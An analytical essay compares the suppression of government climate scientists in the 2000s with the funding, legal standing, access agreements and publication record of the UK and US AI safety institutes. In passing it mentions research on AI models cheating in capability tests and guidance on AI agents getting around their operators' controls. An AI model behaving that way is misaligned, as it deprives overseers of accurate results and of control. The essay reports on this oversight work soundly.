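# Where the climate-science suppression precedent fails to fit government AI safety experts

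## What happened to government climate scientists, and what is it used to argue about AI experts?

In the 2000s and early 2010s, political appointees and press offices in the United States and Canada restricted what some government climate scientists could tell the public, reworded official documents based on their work, and kept journalists away from them. People sometimes use this record, the "climate precedent", as a guide to what may happen to government experts on AI risk, who work at small public institutes that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities.

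"Suppression" here means withholding, altering or delaying an expert finding because its content is politically unwelcome. It does not include correcting a defect in a finding or holding back a result whose release would cause real danger. American law does not define the term. The NASA Office of Inspector General looked for a definition in its *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) and used academic ones, such as obstructing the release of findings for reasons other than scientific validity. That wording makes no exception for dangerous releases. Climate scientists seldom needed one, because temperature records don't help anyone build a weapon, but people who test how useful AI systems are to attackers do need it.

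### NASA and James Hansen

James Hansen, a climate scientist, had run NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York since 1981. On 6 December 2005 he told a scientific meeting in San Francisco that warming of two to three degrees would eventually raise sea levels by 25 metres, and that slower growth in greenhouse gas emissions could still prevent it. He said the views were his own. Two days later a National Public Radio producer asked to interview him. The press office at NASA headquarters, run by political appointees, offered two of his managers instead and refused when the producer wanted only Hansen. A headquarters press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen went ahead. On 15 December, after a television report on the institute's temperature figures for 2005, the same office told the institute to clear every interview with headquarters and to remove the figures from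 its website. The figures were back online a day later.

The press office also rewrote news releases. One NASA scientist drafted a release saying that the 2005 Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth largest on record. The published version opened by calling the hole smaller than in previous years, and reporters then asked him why it had shrunk. When another draft described the retreat of Arctic sea ice, a 24-year-old appointee added that the ice "could grow back thicker". Scientists got most of the additions removed, but the argument took so long that NASA missed its deadline for a news release. It published the story on its website as a feature instead, which journalists were less likely to pick up. The University of Colorado, whose researchers had contributed to the work, issued its own news release.

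After 14 senators asked for an investigation, the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded in June 2008 that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in the releases and interviews it controlled. The finding is narrower than the word "censorship" suggests. The investigators found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had ordered any of this, and no interference with the research itself, which continued to appear in journals and at conferences. Hansen gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, eventually including one to National Public Radio. The evidence about motive was circumstantial, but the investigators thought it favoured the scientists over the press officials, who blamed the volume and poor quality of the drafts. The investigators had little power to compel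 cooperation, and the White House science office never gave them a decision on their requests for further interviews, so their failure to find orders from above does not show that there were none.

### The White House edits

Officials closer to President George W. Bush edited scientific reports. Philip Cooney was chief of staff at the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates environmental policy. He was a lawyer who had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where he had led the climate team. In 2002 and 2003, he and a colleague edited four drafts of the Strategic Plan of the Climate Change Science Program, which was meant to guide federal research.

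In *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform counted at least 294 edits to one draft plan. At least 181 exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty, and at least 113 more played down the human role in warming. When lawmakers questioned Cooney at a hearing in March 2007, they cited the figure of 181, which leaves out the second group (Los Angeles Times, 2007). Some edits changed a single word. Warming that "will" affect Arctic land became warming that "may" affect it, and model runs that had "demonstrated" something now "indicated" it. Dozens of the changes remained in the published plan.

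Cooney also edited the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) draft report on the state of the environment. He deleted a sentence quoting the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific advisory body, on the build-up of greenhouse gases from human activity, and added a reference to a paper funded by the American Petroleum Institute. EPA staff told the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, that she could accept the edits and be criticized for poor science, drop the climate section, or hold out for a compromise they doubted was available, and she chose to drop the section.

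Cooney's defence was that his office only recommended changes, as part of an ordinary review among agencies, and that his recommendations followed the National Academy's 2001 report. This defence has some merit, because the Academy had attributed recent warming mostly to human activity but added that natural variability might explain a significant part. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform replied that he had picked out the Academy's caveats while deleting or diluting its main conclusions. It also had his covering note on the EPA draft, which read "These changes must be made." The committee approved its report on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007), and Republicans objected that an administration which had spent some $37 billion on climate science could hardly be accused of interfering with it. The vote is a reason to discount the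 committee's stronger language about a "systematic effort", but it matters less for the count of edits, which rests on dated drafts.

### Canada under Stephen Harper

In Canada, under the Conservative prime minister Stephen Harper, the government mainly controlled access to scientists. Environment Canada, the federal environment department, introduced new interview rules in 2007. The department's head of communications, Quinn (2010), proposed a media policy in *Media Relations Protocol*, a set of slides that later became public. He wrote that the aim was "one department, one voice". An employee who took a journalist's call had to tell a supervisor and the media office. Media office staff could let the expert answer with approved lines, answer themselves, or pass the call to the minister's office. One reason Quinn gave was that interviews sometimes surprised the minister. He also wrote that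 scientists would still be encouraged to speak about their results.

In an internal analysis leaked by an employee, department officials wrote that media coverage of climate science had fallen by more than 80%. Global News gave the details in *Climate-change scientists feel 'muzzled' by Ottawa*, reporting that four prominent scientists appeared in 12 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2008, down from 99 in the same months of 2007. Some of that drop may reflect a quieter news year, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published four reports in 2007. The department replied that it had answered 254 climate requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009, and that its scientists published about 700 peer-reviewed articles a year.

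Later evidence covers all federal scientists, not only those who work on climate. In June 2013 their union, PIPSC, invited 15,398 members to answer a survey, and 4,069 (26%) did. *The Big Chill*, PIPSC's account of the results, reports that nine in ten did not feel free to speak to the media about their work. Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey* reports the more telling result that 24% said they had been directly asked to exclude or alter information for non-scientific reasons. The response rate was low, and aggrieved scientists were probably more likely to reply. But the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, in its *2017-2018 Annexes*, reported similar fear among the public servants its investigators met. That inquiry covered five institutions from 2002 to 2014, a period that began before Harper took office. The commissioner found the written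 media policies acceptable but faulted how officials applied them.

### What the cases have in common

The scientists in all three cases worked for large organisations with a public record. NASA's Earth science budget was $1.325 billion in fiscal year 2006, although Hansen's institute had only about 160 people. The IPCC and the National Academy had already endorsed the central finding, that the planet was warming and that human activity was the likely main cause. The people who blocked or reworded it worked in press offices, a minister's office or the White House and had done none of the research. They controlled how the government spoke about climate but had very little control over what the world knew about it, because outsiders could find the original work and see the distortion. Outsiders could compare the Academy's report with Cooney's edits, or read the university's news release on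 the sea ice when NASA had issued none.

In one American episode, scientists disagreed about the underlying question. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials at the White House and the Commerce Department steered broadcasters towards government scientists who saw no link between warming and stronger hurricanes. Kent Laborde, a press officer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that there was not necessarily a consensus on the link. Max Mayfield, who directed the National Hurricane Center and had played down the link in testimony, said that nobody had told him what to say. When experts honestly disagree, choosing which of them speak to the press leaves outsiders far less evidence of interference than changing "will" to "may" in a scientist's text. Where experts disagree about AI risk, this kind of selection would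 be just as hard to prove.

### The two AI institutes

AISI is the British government's institute for testing advanced AI. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff study frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A central part of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a company gives them access to a model before its public release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse.

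CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It does similar testing and also works on technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Below, "CAISI" means the American body in any year, except where the name itself is the subject, and "AISI" always means the British one.

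### From climate scientists to AI experts

People can draw three inferences from the climate cases. The simplest is a prediction that governments will also suppress their AI safety experts. A government that counts on AI for growth or military advantage has reason to dislike news that a leading model is dangerous, much as the Bush administration had reason to dislike news about carbon dioxide. Reports of interference from scientists other than Hansen give the prediction some support. In a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, 150 federal climate scientists at eight agencies reported at least one incident over five years.

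The precedent is also used to argue that going public can work. NASA's leaders told investigators that they first heard of the dispute from the *New York Times* on 29 January 2006. Five days later the agency's head issued a statement on scientific openness, and by 30 March he had announced a new media policy. Hansen was famous, a congressional committee took up his case, and his superiors wanted the story to stop. Publicity did much less for Canadian scientists, who lacked those advantages. Press reports of muzzling began in February 2008, and the union was still documenting the problem in 2013.

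The last inference drawn from the precedent is that scientific integrity policies, an agency's rules against political interference with its scientists' findings and public statements, will protect AI experts too. NASA's 2006 media policy, which bars press staff from changing scientific data when they edit, supports this, and the NASA Office of Inspector General knew of no complaints under it through 2007. But before the policy, press officials were already acting against NASA's founding statute, which directs the agency to spread its results as widely as practicable. Canada's written policies were also sound. Rules seem to help most when someone senior to the press office wants them enforced.

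People make the comparison with AI more often in passing than as a developed argument. A former NIST employee has likened events there to the treatment of climate research, but sustained defences and criticisms of the comparison are both hard to find. The five conditions below therefore come from the three climate cases rather than an existing framework. Each condition shaped how those cases turned out.

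| Condition | In the climate cases | The question for AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional standing | Large agencies, known for their science | Could a government shrink or redirect the institute with little notice? |
| Independent evidence | Other scientists held the data or could gather their own | Can anyone check a result without the AI company's help? |
| Openness | Journals and conferences carried the research | How much is secret, and for what reason? |
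| Scientific agreement | The IPCC and the National Academy had endorsed the main finding | Is there an accepted view for an official to distort? |
| Legal protection | A statutory duty to publish; Hansen kept his post | What happens to an official who speaks out? |

These conditions affect the three inferences differently. A small, new institute without standing may be easier to suppress than NASA was, so the lack of standing could strengthen the forecast of suppression but weaken the advice to go public. Independent evidence and scientific agreement matter most for detection, because without them outsiders might never learn that anyone had altered a finding. Legal protection affects who bears the consequences when an expert follows Hansen's example.

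## How do the AI institutes compare with climate agencies in size, age and legal standing?

NASA was 47 years old when its press office tried to manage James Hansen, and its founding statute required it to spread its results widely. AISI and CAISI are about three years old, and no statute establishes either. The table compares them with Hansen's former workplace, the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the main American agency for weather, ocean and climate data.

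| | NOAA | Goddard Institute | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1970 | 1961 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Staff | About 12,000 at the start of 2025, fewer since | About 160 in the mid-2000s | More than three times as many as CAISI | A small team |
| Annual budget | About $6 billion | A share of NASA's Earth science budget, about $2 billion | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
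| Legal basis | A presidential reorganisation plan, plus many statutes that give it duties | None of its own; part of NASA | None of its own; part of a government department | None of its own; part of NIST |
| Regulatory powers | Over fisheries and marine wildlife, not emissions | None | None | None |
| Main duties | Forecasts, ocean and climate records, fisheries | Climate models, global temperature record | Testing frontier models, safety and security research | Testing American and foreign models, voluntary guidelines |

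The AI institutes differ less from climate agencies in legal standing than in age and size. President Nixon created NOAA by a reorganisation plan, and Congress has never passed a founding act for it, although many statutes assign it duties. The Goddard Institute resembles CAISI more closely than NOAA does, since it is a small unit inside a larger agency and has no statute of its own.

The Goddard Institute has a temperature record going back to 1880, which researchers around the world use, and a parent agency with a legal duty to publish. CAISI's parent, NIST, also has statutory duties, but they concern measurement and voluntary standards. CAISI's own work, such as its testing agreements with AI companies, has no basis in statute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre. AISI's position is similar. It belongs to the Department for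 Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers could merge or close it without a vote in Parliament.

### CAISI's budget

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put it at $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of AISI's. In July, Transformer had put it at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. These ratios imply similar budgets for AISI, about $80 million and a little under $90 million. The disagreement is about what to count as CAISI's budget.

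Congress appropriates the $10 million. CAISI received that amount in fiscal year 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, because Transformer spreads the award over two years. A board of federal technology officials invests the fund in other agencies' projects, typically to replace ageing computer systems. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects, according to *Small Savings Achieved So Far, but Substantial Future Savings Expected* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

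The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, announced CAISI's award in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the award by saying that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. Accounts differ on whether CAISI must repay the money. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, while Transformer calls it a loan. In 2025 the fund's managers said in GSA's *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model* that they would seek full repayment from agencies. If that policy applies to CAISI, the $15 million overstates what it can count on, because CAISI would have to repay part of it from later budgets.

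Either figure is small for the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* counts a role for the Commerce Department in nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy. Several of those recommendations involve the kind of work CAISI does, including methods for evaluating models and work on security risks.

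### Why standing changes the method

Ending NASA's climate research in 2005 would have been hard. Congress had voted more than a billion dollars for Earth science, so stopping it would have meant a budget fight. Outsiders relied on the temperature series and would soon have noticed a gap. Career civil servants could be dismissed only through formal procedures, and any of them could become a witness. Political appointees therefore focused on press releases, interviews and the wording of plans. This took little effort, but it left drafts that investigators could later compare.

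An official who dislikes CAISI's findings has easier options, such as letting its funding stagnate while its workload grows, or leaving it without a leader. It has had no permanent director since July 2026, when the last one resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Its priorities can also change without legislation, because no law fixes the five focus areas listed in slides from NIST (2026), which include spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China.

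Officials can also make decisions without CAISI's findings. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the evaluations seem to have had little influence, and the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds, so advisers can ignore its reports and don't need to rewrite them.

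These methods are harder to prove than edits, and sometimes they are not hostile. Congress set CAISI's flat budget, for example, and the administration's own science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". The flat budget looks more like congressional inertia than a plan to silence anyone. Underfunding also doesn't fit the definition of suppression used here, which requires someone to withhold, alter or delay a finding. An understaffed office produces fewer findings, so people who learned from the climate cases to watch only for censored documents could miss the institute's decline.

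AISI is better protected than CAISI at present, but its protection depends on political support, which a prime minister less interested in AI risk could withdraw without repealing any law. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI's bigger budget and close ties to government have given it more influence, although companies choose what to include in those documents.

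The climate agencies' advantages also have limits. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of recently hired NOAA employees, and many more staff took early retirement or paid offers to resign. The Goddard Institute lost the lease on its New York building that spring. The White House also asked Congress to cut NOAA's 2026 budget by about a quarter and close its research office. Congress refused most of this. NOAA's legal duties and its supporters in Congress thus protected much of its funding, but it still lost many staff. The climate agencies are better protected than CAISI, but only by degree, and the record of the 2000s is an incomplete guide even to how governments now treat climate scientists.

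### The bills that would put CAISI into law

Members of both parties have tried to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed that Congress should put the centre into law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, a narrower job than testing models for dangerous abilities.

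Obernolte's first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override many state AI laws, and by July Transformer judged that this provision had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress. The sponsors began trying to pass parts of it separately.

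The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) was introduced on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, rename the centre again, and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many specialist technical staff the centre could hire.

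An authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, so even the $100 million version would not guarantee CAISI any funding. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish and give it duties that a president could not remove by announcement, but it would not oblige anyone to follow the centre's advice.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is not known to have got further than the committee vote. In late November, Obernolte said that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before 3 January 2027, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The version it describes carries $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029, the same as the Great American AI Act draft. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses, and Democrats then take control of both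 chambers. They may give CAISI more, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the larger sum. But the partnership behind the draft is under strain. Trahan may go ahead with a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

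### Does being small and hard to replace protect the staff?

A small team of scarce experts is arguably safer than a large agency. AI companies want to hire the same people, so experts whom officials mistreat can leave for a better salary, and a minister who wants good advice has a reason to keep them happy. Kratsios told the July hearing that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI's reputation also supports the argument. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI.

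But the threat of leaving restrains a government only if it would miss the experts' work. AISI's funding and access to the prime minister suggest that British governments have valued their team. The American evidence is less encouraging. ABC News reports departures from CAISI without giving a number, and according to a careers page that NIST (2026) updated on 30 September, neither the Frontier Assessment team nor the Partnerships team was hiring. If experts leave and nobody replaces them, the office shrinks without any official having to dismiss anyone.

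Experts who can easily leave are also less likely to resist from within. Hansen had run his institute for 24 years when the dispute began and had good reason to stay and fight for it. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty", short spells in government between other jobs. An expert on a two-year tour has less to defend and can move on. But people who have left can speak at less risk to themselves. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, but they insisted on anonymity to protect those still working there.

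Recruiting from AI companies creates a conflict of interest that government climate scientists rarely faced. CAISI tests models from firms where some of its staff have worked and others may hope to work. A tester might be too lenient with a future employer or too hard on a former employer's rival. Christiano's background is no evidence that he does either, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. The conflict may grow as CAISI relies on looser arrangements than ordinary federal employment. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher positions alongside federal jobs. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to put the centre into law, would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

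Philip Cooney, the official who made the White House edits, had spent years at the American Petroleum Institute, and critics used this against him. At the AI institutes, the experts themselves may have the industry ties. A politician who wants to dismiss an unwelcome result about a company's model could point to the tester's last job, and sometimes the objection would be fair.

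## What changes when the evidence belongs to the companies being tested?

A tester accused of bias has a good answer if somebody else can repeat the test. Climate scientists can usually repeat each other's work. Four groups separately calculate the planet's average temperature: NASA's Goddard Institute, NOAA, the UK Met Office with the University of East Anglia, and Berkeley Earth, a Californian non-profit. All four start from readings taken at weather stations and sea, most of which anyone can download. Each then uses its own methods to fill gaps and correct for changes such as a station that moved.

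NASA's press office therefore had little to gain in December 2005 by ordering the Goddard Institute to take its figures offline. NOAA and the British group were doing the same calculation, and any capable researcher could have done it too. Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the existing records, began his own in 2010 when he co-founded Berkeley Earth. Part of his funding came from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, but he found almost the same warming as the other groups.

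The records are only partly independent. NASA and NOAA share many of their station readings, so an error there would affect both. The University of East Anglia held some readings under confidentiality agreements with national weather services, and it refused requests for them before releasing nearly all of them in 2011. NASA ranked 2005 as the warmest year on record, while the British group ranked it second to 1998, largely because NASA estimated temperatures for parts of the Arctic that have few stations. Scientists could trace the difference because both groups had described their methods.

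The evidence about an unreleased AI model sits on the developer's own computers. AISI and CAISI see it only if the company lets them.

### How the institutes get access

The American arrangement dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with CAISI, though no law required them to. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for CAISI to receive major new models before and after release. CAISI, working with AISI, planned to send the companies suggestions for making the models safer.

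On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes closer testing than the 2024 announcement did. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

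The May announcement soon disappeared from the website. White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. Transformer noted that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Copies of the text survive, and CAISI went on testing models. The announcement contained no test results, so its removal does not fit the definition of suppression used here. But it took away nearly all the information the public had, which was the government's own account of which companies had agreed to testing and on what general terms.

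AISI also needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models, because no British law obliges developers to hand them over. The British government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are public but not legally binding, and they set out broad areas of cooperation without detailed terms for testing.

### The terms on secrecy

Neither American announcement explains what CAISI must keep confidential, whether a company may review or block a report before publication, or how a company could withdraw. The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. It also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

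Some of the missing terms can be guessed. A memorandum of understanding normally records the parties' intentions without binding them, so a company could probably stop supplying models at short notice. Confidentiality terms almost certainly exist, because no developer would lend out a model without safeguards and let the borrower describe everything it found. It is much harder to guess whether companies can review or block reports. Joint research agreements commonly include a right to check drafts for trade secrets, which is fairly harmless, but a right to veto the conclusions would matter far more. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has granted either.

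American law allows stronger secrecy if the agreements count as cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or other resources for specified research. Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*) forbids officials to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that they obtain from the partner. It also lets them protect the results of the joint research for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if those results would have been confidential had the partner supplied them.

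The second rule is the important one for AI testing. Ordinary freedom-of-information law would already give a company's trade secrets some protection. A government tester's own finding, such as that a model can break into a particular kind of network, did not come from the company, but the law on CRADAs lets officials treat it as if it had. Under the five-year limit, officials could have withheld a result from December 2024 until the end of 2029, when few people would still be using the model. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years for technologies that need longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology, but that would be hard to justify for models that companies start selling within months.

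On the public evidence, the agreements with the model developers are not CRADAs, or at least nobody has called them that. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and the spokesperson used the same term in 2026. CAISI does use the CRADA label for other agreements. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one with a non-profit that writes privacy software, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. But the legal definition covers "any agreement" with the required features, whatever its title. If a developer contributes a model and CAISI contributes testers for a specified research project, the arrangement might qualify, but that can't be settled until the documents are published.

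Even a CRADA would not force CAISI to withhold its results. By law, officials "may" protect joint results, and NIST has told prospective partners that it emphasises publication. It usually offers up to one year of protection, if its lead researcher thinks that appropriate, and reserves five years for extraordinary cases that a laboratory director approves. If CAISI's agreements followed this practice, most results from 2024 and early 2025 would have been free for release by the May 2026 announcement. A long silence would then mean that officials had chosen not to publish or had promised the company more protection than usual.

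### Who could repeat a withheld result?

The table compares the temperature figures that NASA took down in December 2005 with an imagined case in which CAISI finds that an unreleased model is unusually good at cyberattacks and nobody publishes the result.

| | Temperature figure for 2005 | Cyber test of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could repeat it? | NOAA, the British group, or any competent researcher | The company, AISI if it has access, or an evaluator the company invites |
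| What would they need? | Station and ocean readings, mostly public | The model, possibly without safeguards, and the test tasks |
| When? | Within weeks | While the company allows it; for everyone else, after release |
| With what version? | The same year's readings, processed slightly differently | Before release, perhaps the same version; afterwards, the public one, with safeguards on |
| What would a different answer mean? | A difference in method, which others can trace | An error in the first test, a change to the model, or a safeguard doing its job |

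The last two rows of the table describe the most serious problems. Companies keep adjusting a model until release and often afterwards. In their December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, CAISI and AISI said they had evaluated "a version" of the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An outsider who tests the public version of a model may find it harmless because the company has fixed the problem that government experts found, or because safeguards are hiding an ability that somebody could later unlock. Neither would show that the experts were wrong, but a government that had buried their finding could cite the harmless public version in its defence.

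Sometimes the testers have a good reason to keep part of the evidence private. Scale AI and CAISI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that tests how models handle requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the builders held the data back because models learn from widely distributed tests, which makes later scores unreliable. Keeping the data private also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Climate scientists can publish temperature readings without making later ones less reliable.

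Open-weight models come much closer to the temperature record, because once a developer publishes the parameters, it can't withdraw the copies others have made. A university can run the same model that CAISI ran, remove the safeguards and compare answers. OpenMined's work with CAISI might eventually help with closed models too, because its software is meant to let evaluators measure a model that its owner keeps confidential. This work is still research, and evaluators would still need the owner's agreement.

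### What has CAISI published?

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It appears to have published two reports of its own on closed American models. Both date from late 2024, before the change of administration, and CAISI wrote them with UK AISI, which lists them among its publications. One covered an Anthropic model. The other tested the biological, cyber and software development abilities of OpenAI's o1, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised it for general readers.

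Two out of more than 40 is less than one in 20, though the true proportion could be somewhat higher. CAISI has not explained how it counts, and several rounds of testing on one model might count as several evaluations. CAISI has published other measurements of American models, but mostly for comparison in its reports on Chinese ones, such as the May 2026 finding reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

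Companies have published a little more. In September 2025 CAISI reported that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had led to security improvements, and it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the details (NIST, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, 2025). OpenAI's post described flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and said the company had fixed them within one business day. CAISI's findings on each company therefore reached the public only through that company.

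System cards, the safety documents released with new models, have provided even less. The cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list nothing from CAISI. In December 2024, OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests in its card for o1 but said they were "not included in this report". That omission did little harm, because the institutes published the results themselves. A similar omission now could leave no public record of the results.

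For most of the 40 evaluations, outsiders don't know the model, the date or the result. The June 2026 order to stop publishing can't explain this, because CAISI's last known report on a closed American model came out about 18 months earlier. Possible reasons include the new administration's priorities, a tiny staff with little time to write reports, and promises to companies. Many of the results may also be unremarkable, and a test that finds nothing alarming in a model the company never releases is unlikely to be published in any field.

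CAISI does publish lessons without naming developers. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* includes a post on how models can cheat in tests of their ability to carry out tasks. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these drew partly on CAISI's testing of frontier models. Such guidance is useful to engineers, but customers and legislators can't learn from it which model has the problem.

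### The company as a second gatekeeper

Oil companies had strong reasons to dislike climate science, and Philip Cooney brought their trade association's outlook into the White House, but the companies did not control the temperature data. Exxon's own scientists were projecting global warming from the late 1970s. The company could not hide the warming by expressing doubt in public, because university and government researchers reached the same conclusions from their own data.

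An AI company has much more control over what outsiders can learn. It can refuse to supply a model, supply it too late for thorough testing, or omit a finding from its system card. It may also have a right to object to drafts. It might not need to do any of this, because an institute that depends on next year's access has a reason to soften this year's report without being asked. Such softening is the hardest to detect because it leaves no edited draft and perhaps no email, and the tester may sincerely believe the milder wording is fairer.

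A company would usually hold back a result for commercial rather than political reasons, so this is not suppression in the sense used here. But commercial and political motives can combine. If ministers want AI investment and a company threatens to take its business elsewhere, an official who withholds a result to please the company is also protecting government policy. An investigator who looked only for orders from a minister's office, as NASA's investigators looked for orders from the White House, would miss the company's threat.

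OpenAI has argued for a stronger CAISI, which counts against the simple version of this worry, in which companies capture the institutes and silence them. In June 2026, while security officials were taking more control of model testing, OpenAI held discussions with the administration about preserving the centre's power. It also published a policy blueprint that asked for more resources and responsibilities for the centre, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, praised CAISI's testing to reporters. If OpenAI had wanted no outside scrutiny, it would have let CAISI weaken.

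OpenAI may still have had self-interested reasons. The likely alternative to CAISI was a process led by security agencies, and analysts quoted in the Wall Street Journal report thought companies might worry that national-security officials would judge their models risky and slow their release. A civilian institute with no power to block anything is easier to work with, and its involvement reassures customers. OpenAI's lobbying is good evidence that the company wants some government testing, but weaker evidence that it would welcome a damaging report.

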